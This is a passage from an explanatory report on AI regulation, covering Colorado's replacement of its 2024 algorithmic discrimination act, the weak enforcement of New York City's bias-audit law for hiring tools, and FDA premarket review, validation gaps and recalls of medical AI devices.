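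Federal pressure followed in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and it cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a bad one. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Colorado now had reason to expect a lawsuit.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing the act, and the Justice Department then intervened in the case. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and he and xAI jointly asked the court to put that in an order. According to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, the court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. Because both sides had asked for the order, it does not show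 whether the judge thought the act was lawful.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The federal campaign continued after the repeal. In July, a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still cited Colorado's ban, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

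### The old duties and the new ones

The new act covers "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a decision in roughly the same fields as before, except legal services. The main changes, taken from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, are as follows:

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
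| Risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | At first, then every year and after substantial changes | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public statement on managing discrimination risks | Yes | Dropped |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limits, and how it tested the system before sale | Uses, data, limits and instructions |
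| Notice before the decision | Normally sent directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's part in it, and the data used | The decision and the system's part in it, within 30 days; more on request |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if "commercially reasonable" |
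| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

Lowenstein Sandler (2026), another law firm, lists notice before the decision among the duties removed, but the new text keeps it in this lighter form.

Most of the surviving duties concern individual decisions, while most of the repealed ones concern the system as a whole. The supermarket chain can now start using the CV program without testing it, as long as it puts a notice on its careers page. If the program rejects a qualified 54-year-old, she receives an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a person to reconsider. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the program, and look at the evidence, such as her CV, rather than simply accept the score.

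This could help her more than an impact assessment kept on file. But a reviewer who looks at one application cannot see that the program rejects older people three times as often as applicants in general. Someone would have to count hundreds of cases to find that, and the new act doesn't require it.

The new act also gives vendors less reason to test. The old act required developers to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations, but the new one requires them to disclose only known limitations. A vendor that has never tested its program on older applicants may therefore have nothing to disclose about how it treats them.

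The replacement is tougher in one respect. If a court finds unlawful discrimination under existing state law, it must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and a contract generally cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. In Shavell's terms, Colorado has moved from regulation towards liability. Applicants who receive the notices will still find it hard to prove a pattern of discrimination, since each explanation covers only that applicant's case.

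The new act also has wide exemptions. It adds special provisions for health-care organisations, insurers, lenders, schools and federally regulated medical devices, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The hospital triage program from earlier sections would largely fall outside the act. However, the act covers non-profits and has no exemption for small organisations, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

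### Penalties and the people to impose them

Only the attorney general could enforce either act, and neither let individuals sue for a violation. Neither set its own fine. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and treats each affected consumer as a separate violation. If the chain failed to send explanations to 100 rejected applicants, it could in theory owe $2 million.

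A first offender will usually pay nothing. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, he must send the company a notice of violation and give it 60 days to cure the problem before he can sue. A company that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly has no right to this grace period. The rule protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it also lets a company that never looked into its duties wait for a letter before complying. A company can easily provide a notice it failed to give, but it is much harder to give back a job that has gone to someone else.

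The chance of receiving such a letter seems low. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week, to oversee every employer, lender, landlord and college in the state that uses such software. The department can move other staff onto a big case, and complaints from applicants will help it find some violations. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has given time to cure violations, so outsiders will be able to see how actively he enforces the act.

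### Where the rules and the lawsuit stand

The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a first draft on 11 August. It issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

The drafts are much more precise than the act. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August version barred the human reviewer from using automated decision-making technology to help with the review. The October version requires deployers to name the specific data broker, school or other source of their data. It also presumes that a program's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the outcome was consistent with it.

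The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to that presumption because it applies even to a recruiter who reaches the same conclusion independently (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The objection is fair, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, any employer could avoid the act by claiming that its recruiters had decided independently.

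The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. Weiser has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw replies that such a promise does not bind Weiser. At the same hearing, consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for stronger rules.

The lawsuit could delay enforcement further. The April order bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs before the judge rules on a new injunction request by xAI, or within 14 days after that ruling. It also covers replacement laws passed in the same session. xAI had until 11 June to make the request. Enforcement was still suspended on 8 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). If the order is still in place on 1 January, companies' duties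 will begin before anyone can enforce them.

### Too vague, or never given a chance?

One explanation for the repeal is that the 2024 act's duties were too vague for anyone to comply with. The text gives this some support. It sets no numerical thresholds for "reasonable care" or "reasonably foreseeable", and the attorney general's rules, which could have explained these terms, never came into force. The company with the CV program could not have known whether a 10% rejection rate for older applicants would breach the act. The governor who signed the act was unhappy with it long before xAI sued, and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored it, also sponsored its replacement.

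However, Polis and the companies complained mainly about complexity and burden, which is a different problem from vagueness. Some of the duties that legislators dropped were fairly exact. For example, the act listed what an impact assessment had to contain and when the next one was due. Courts have also applied "reasonable care" to new products for generations, usually working out its meaning case by case. And the new act has vague terms too, such as "commercially reasonable". When the attorney general tried to make its duties more precise, the Chamber objected that the drafts were too prescriptive.

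The other explanation is that organised opposition got the duties repealed before anyone could test them. The sequence of events fits this explanation. Industry had proposed edits within seven months, the federal government singled out the act, and legislators introduced the replacement four days after the court order. Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises companies on the law, names industry pushback and the lawsuit among the reasons for the revision. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), the replacement omits "many of the most controversial elements" of the old act.

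The timing alone doesn't prove that the pressure was decisive. Legislators had been trying to revise the act for two years, and the replacement had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Some legislators may have changed their minds on the merits, while others may have accepted a weaker law to avoid losing the whole act in court.

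The second explanation still accounts better for what legislators removed. If vagueness had been the main problem, they could have kept the impact assessments and ordered the attorney general to define them, as they did for the new explanations. They could also have tried the assessments for a year and reviewed the results. Because they did not, there are no figures on what the assessments would have cost a Colorado employer or how many programs like the one in Denver they would have caught.

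## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools: a duty few were seen to follow

Unlike Colorado's 2024 act, New York City's law on hiring software took effect, so researchers could study how employers responded. The city enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. The law forbids employers to use certain hiring tools unless an outside auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

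### What employers have to do

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates in the city or to evaluate staff for promotion. Remote jobs count if they report mainly to a New York office. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique, and must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules limit this to three situations:

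- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- it gives the output more weight than any other factor
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds

An employer with such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the latest audit on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper says this notice must mention a right to "opt out" by asking for another selection process. But Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* that the employer has to provide an alternative only if another law requires one, for instance for a disabled applicant, so other candidates can avoid the tool only by not applying.

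These duties fall on the deployer, and the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, so the auditor may be working for a client that can't give it access to the model or the training data.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the maximum total fine is unclear. Job applicants cannot sue under this law.

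### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often.

Suppose the supermarket chain from the previous section also hires in New York, where it sets its CV program to pass the top quarter of applicants to recruiters. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the program passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%. The impact ratio for women is

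0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

American employers usually compare this number with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines on employment discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The chain would have had to pass at least 240 women to reach 0.8. A lower ratio does not prove that the chain broke the law, because it may be able to show that what the program measures matters for the job. The chain could still be sued if its ratio were higher.

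Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no pass mark. The chain can publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the program, although it could still be liable under other discrimination laws.

For tools that give scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The CV program gives every applicant a score, so an auditor might treat it as a scoring tool. If 520 men and 480 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92. This is higher than the earlier 0.67, for the same applicants and scores, because the gap between men and women is widest near the top. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the median for this reason. Employers choose their own cut-offs, and an applicant who scores just above the median may have no chance of an interview.

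### What the audit leaves out

The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, so the chain could pass every audit the city requires without anyone noticing that the CV program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants over 50.

The audit also doesn't test whether the program can tell good workers from bad ones. Impact ratios close to 1 are no evidence that it can, because a program that picked names at random would have them too, given enough applicants. This omission also matters for fairness, since an employer with a low ratio may have to defend it by showing that the program measures something relevant to the job.

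Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically sound because small groups' ratios can vary widely by chance. In a pool of 2,000 applicants, 2% is 40 people. If the program treats everyone alike and passes a quarter of them, chance alone will give a group of 40 a ratio below 0.8 nearly one time in five. But the rule often means that Native American and Pacific Islander applicants get no figure. Any law that made 0.8 a pass mark would face the same difficulty with small groups and would need a minimum group size.

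Finally, the employer doesn't have to supply most of the data. Auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, or use "test data" if there are too few real records. An employer that sets a very high cut-off could therefore publish a reassuring ratio based largely on data from companies with lower cut-offs.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a determined job-seeker could find. In October and November 2023 they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, along with their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked everything the students found and then emailed the employers to ask what they had missed, which turned up two more audits. The final counts were as follows:

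| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Summaries of the study give different totals depending on what they count. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits, but the 391 include employers that weren't hiring in the city at the time, so 14 of 267 is the fairer figure. Gerchick and colleagues cite 13 audit reports because some of the 18 employers had posted the same document from a shared vendor. Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice.

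Even trained searchers had trouble finding the audits, which turned up in website footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions, mixed in with privacy notices and diversity reports. Fewer than a third of the documents that students took for bias audits were genuine, and none of the genuine ones explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. An applicant who understood a ratio of 0.67 would still not know whether the chain's human recruiters were any fairer, because the law doesn't require figures on them.

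The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. The search took place about four months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

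An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law, because the employer itself decides whether the law covers its tool. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit that it prefers not to show anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and reject the conclusion that 95% of employers were breaking the law.

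The definition gives employers a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. Suppose one company bases its decisions 40% on a program's score, 30% on experience and 30% on an interview. The score has the most weight, so the law applies. A second company uses the same program but gives the score 45% and the interview 55%. It needs no audit because the interview outweighs the score, even though it relies on the score more than the first company does. Applicants can't check these weights, and recruiters may not follow them in practice.

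Employers used this leeway. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, which complies with the law and might be what some of its supporters wanted.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. But an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software only stores CVs, so the same caution applies.

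Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would then have to pay for audits of scores that their recruiters barely look at. A cheaper option would be to make employers that claim to be outside the law say so in a public register, much as the EU AI Act does with providers that exempt themselves, so that the city would at least know which employers to question.

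### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. (A report can cover several tools or jobs.)

Just over half of the audits, 53%, had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The earlier study looks far more favourable, with only nine of its 386 ratios below 0.8. Part of the difference is that the 53% counts audits rather than ratios, so an audit with 20 ratios is included even if only one is low. The later collection is also much larger.

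Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The researchers worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x more applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

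Both figures treat all the applicants with missing data as members of the group. The lower one is correct if the tool rejected them all, and the upper one if it selected them all. Suppose the chain's program had passed 30% of men and 240 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of exactly 0.8, but another 500 applicants had not stated their sex. The women's rate could then be anywhere from 16% to 49%. If the men's rate stayed at 30%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.64.

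On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely, because the applicants who did not answer probably don't all belong to one group. If they resembled the applicants who did answer, the share would fall to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that some employers and vendors present as proof of fairness.

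Some audits had worse problems. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the ratios did not measure the tool's behavior. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the city's definition. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed one.

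Audits are due yearly, but the team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Employers or auditors sometimes posted the new audit at the old web address, erasing the previous one. DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, so comparing a tool's results over time depends on volunteers who saved copies.

### When hiding a bad result is cheaper

The law sets no penalty for a bad ratio, only for failing to obtain or publish an audit. But the published figure can help someone suing the employer under other laws, and no safe harbour protects employers that report honestly.

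Suppose the chain has paid for its audit and must decide whether to post its 0.67 ratio. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. If posting the ratio raises the chance of a similar payout by five percentage points, it costs the chain an average of $18,250. Keeping quiet for a year could cost up to $547,500 in fines, at $1,500 a day for one continuing violation. By the first section's comparison of penalty and detection, keeping quiet is cheaper on average unless the chance of the full fine is above one in 30.

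The result depends on these invented odds. A large class action could cost many times as much as the iTutorGroup case, which would make not publishing even more attractive. If the city counted every applicant as a separate violation, publishing would quickly become the cheaper choice.

There is some evidence that employers hide results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below four-fifths, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios in two areas, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. But half of the audits in the later study include a low ratio, so fear of lawsuits doesn't keep every employer from posting one.

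A safe harbour would encourage publication, but it could deprive applicants of a remedy for real discrimination. Raising the chance of detection avoids that trade-off.

### The State Comptroller checks the checker

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is the fullest summary of the review. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same main figures.

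DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP has not confirmed the possible violations, and a single company may account for several. Still, the difference suggests that DCWP had checked little more than whether an audit existed. It did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, which was available to help.

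The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, whose researchers worked on the two studies above. All had published an audit, so they were among the employers that had most visibly tried to comply. The review provides little evidence about employers that published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but complaints were very rare. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Wright and colleagues had understood that DCWP could not investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could and rarely did.

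DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because, under this law, an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of non-compliance whether or not employers comply. The second is more reasonable because DCWP enforces many other laws, including some that protect people from losses that are much easier to prove.

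It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and one in part. It promised to:

- explain how to complain about a hiring tool, and track each complaint
- train staff across its divisions
- consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits every year
- interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate

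It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at some. The refusal to look for violations without complaints matters most, because even if complaints are handled better, applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists.

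### A more active agency in 2026

DCWP's leadership changed a few weeks later. Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026 and chose Samuel Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division.

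Its best-known results concern other laws. In September it won $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *NYC Fast Food and Retail Employers Pay Nearly $2 Million*, which covers settlements over unpredictable work schedules, reports that the administration had by then also obtained more than $8.5 million for workers. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the mayor's first orders to DCWP, which dealt with hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

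No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public, although DCWP may have opened investigations that it hasn't announced. Levine did set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools now. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

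The DoorDash case shows that DCWP can take on a large company, so limited resources are a less convincing excuse than they were in 2025. The 17 possible violations would be an easy place to start, since the Comptroller's staff have already done much of the work. Finding employers that never published an audit would be harder, because DCWP would have to ask them how they use their software.

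## Medical AI in the United States: review by a regulator before sale

American law on medical devices is much stricter than New York City's rule on hiring programs, which lets an employer keep using a program with a poor audit result if it publishes the figures. Software that diagnoses disease generally counts as a device, and its maker usually needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a licence in the terms of the first section, before selling it. The FDA can seize unauthorised devices or ask a court to stop their sale.

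### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what the maker has to submit. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the routes:

- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the statute, is for moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, known as the predicate.
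- **De Novo classification** is for low-risk or moderate-risk devices that are the first of their kind. With no predicate to compare against, the maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and the same technological characteristics. If the technology differs, the maker needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The maker doesn't have to prove that either device improves patients' health.

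Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later products can take the cheaper route by using the new device as a predicate, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains. In early 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Later that year the Israeli company Aidoc used ContaCT as the predicate for BriefCase, which looks for bleeding in the brain. Although the two conditions are very different, both programs are meant to get urgent scans to a doctor sooner.

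Nearly all authorised AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, because most pose a moderate risk and there are now plenty of predicates. This route is also far cheaper. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA's standard fee was $26,067 for a 510(k), $173,782 for a De Novo request and $579,272 for premarket approval. Companies save even more on research, since a 510(k) doesn't require a prospective study, which enrols patients and then follows them.

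The weakness of this route is that a poorly tested device can become the predicate for another. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) argues that gaps in the evidence for one device carry over to later devices that rely on it.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA finds devices by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

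### What one company had to show

The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance. The one for BriefCase, from 2018, describes a test on 198 head scans from three sites, two of them in the United States. About half the scans showed bleeding. The study had two measures, each with a goal of 80%:

- **Sensitivity**, the share of scans with bleeding that the program flagged, was 93.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.6% to 97.6%.
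- **Specificity**, the share of scans without bleeding that it correctly left alone, was 92.3%, with an interval from 85.4% to 96.6%.

Both intervals are entirely above 80%. This evidence is much more definite than anything the NIST framework or the EU AI Act requires a provider to show, because there is a measure, a pass mark and a regulator who reads the result.

The percentages come from a small test, in which the program was right on 88 of 94 scans with bleeding and 96 of 104 without. That result is consistent with the program missing as many as 13% of bleeds, and 94 cases are too few to measure how well it detects an uncommon type of bleed. The study also used old scans, so it couldn't show whether any patient did better because of an alert.

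Results can also vary with the equipment. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, reports that its newer stroke-triage program has a sensitivity of 89.2% on thin-slice scans and 85.7% on thick-slice scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*. A hospital that stores only thick slices should expect the lower figure.

### Why a good test can produce mostly false alarms

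A program can have the same sensitivity and specificity in two hospitals and still be far less useful in one of them. What changes is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. The share of alarms that are correct is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 patients, and 1% of them have the condition, it flags 90 of the 100 who have it. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 patients without it, which adds 990 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

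| Patients with the condition | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The top row resembles the BriefCase test, in which about half the scans showed bleeding. Companies have good reason to build test sets this way, since at 1% prevalence a random sample would need 9,400 scans to include 94 bleeds. But a buyer who sees "90% accurate" in a brochure may expect nine in ten alarms to be correct.

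The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only moves a scan up the queue, a radiologist loses a few minutes, although staff who see eleven false alarms for every true one may begin to ignore them all. If it leads to a biopsy, it harms the patient. The absence of an alarm is more informative at low prevalence. In the 1% case, the program raises no alarm for 8,920 patients and is wrong about only ten of them.

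### Updating a model without a new application

The device laws were designed for products that change little after FDA review, but AI developers often retrain their models, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in its original application which changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

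The maker of a bleeding detector might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from new hospitals. Its plan could require each version to reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on a fixed number of fresh scans, and require the company to tell hospitals what has changed. The company could not release a version that scored 88% on either measure. It would need a separate submission to have the program also look for skull fractures, because the plan does not cover that use.

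This is a sensible way to handle test results going out of date, and the EU AI Act, whose duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, treats planned changes similarly. It depends heavily on the test data being fresh. If a company tests ten retrained versions on the same 94 bleeds and releases the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

### How many devices have had clinical testing?

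Published estimates of the share of medical AI devices that have been clinically tested range from more than half to almost none because researchers count different things. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) counts any clinical performance study reported in the FDA's public documents, including tests on stored scans. A review summarised by IntuitionLabs counts randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to care with or without the device. Lunde searched trial registers and medical journals for prospective trials, then identified those that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

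| Kind of evidence | Devices examined | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported clinical performance study | 903 | 56% |
| Registered prospective trial | 1,357 | 2.5% |
| Randomised trial data | 691 | 1.6% |
| Trial of patient outcomes | 1,357 | 0.2% (three devices) |

It would be unreasonable to expect such a trial for every device. A program that measures the size of an organ needs to measure it correctly, and a trial large enough to detect a change in death rates could take years. The last figure is more troubling for programs that influence treatment directly, because an accurate alarm doesn't help the patient if the doctor already knew about the problem.

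It is harder to excuse that only 56% of the devices have a public study of how well they work on clinical data. The makers of the others may have done such studies and left them out of the summaries, but a hospital has no way of telling.

### Recalls in the first year

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, with 109 recalls.

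Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Of all the AI devices, about 3.4% had a recall within a year of clearance, and 8.2% had one within five years. A recall is often a correction, such as a software patch, and the product stays on the market.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the specialty and the year of clearance. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, and other studies found a similar pattern. In the study of 903 devices, makers had recalled 43, of which only 13 had a reported clinical study. Half of the recalls happened within 1.2 years of authorisation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also ranks missing information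 on clinical studies among the factors most closely associated with recall.

This evidence doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip clinical studies may be careless in other ways too. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. It could also reflect wider use, since faults are more likely to be found in products that more hospitals use. Still, the early timing of the recalls suggests that some of the faults could have been found before clearance.

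### The sepsis model that nobody had to submit

Some of the most widely used medical AI never went through any of the three routes. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The FDA had not reviewed the model, because in 2016 Congress had excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA took until 2022 to settle how it would interpret the exclusion.

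*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It caught just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat in time.

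The researchers also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random scoring would do this 50% of the time. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents, but the researchers found 63% in Michigan.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model to their own patients before relying on it. That is a fair point about one hospital's results, but it also implies that the published accuracy did not carry over without tuning. An FDA review might have caught the problem by requiring data from several hospitals, though the small test sets described above suggest it might not have.

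Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data. That year the FDA stated in guidance that software of this kind is a medical device. In April 2024 the agency granted De Novo authorisation to an AI sepsis test for the first time, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which later products can now cite as a predicate.

### Decision-support software after the 2026 guidance

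The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, as the preamble to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) records. The law itself has not changed. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
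2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The FDA's main concession is for software that gives a single recommendation. It used to expect such software to offer a list of options. Now it does not intend to enforce its medical device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. It did not explain how developers should determine when only one option is appropriate.

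Lawyers disagree about another edit. The 2022 version treated software for urgent decisions as failing the third condition. The new version drops that passage, and JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reads the change as letting companies sell more software without review. Covington points out that the FDA moved the idea to the fourth condition, because a professional in a hurry may not be able to check the software's reasoning, and concludes that little has changed. Covington's reading seems better. The blog DocNotes (2026) says that software detecting sepsis or stroke from real-time data is still a device under the new text, while a calculator of long-term risk may not be.

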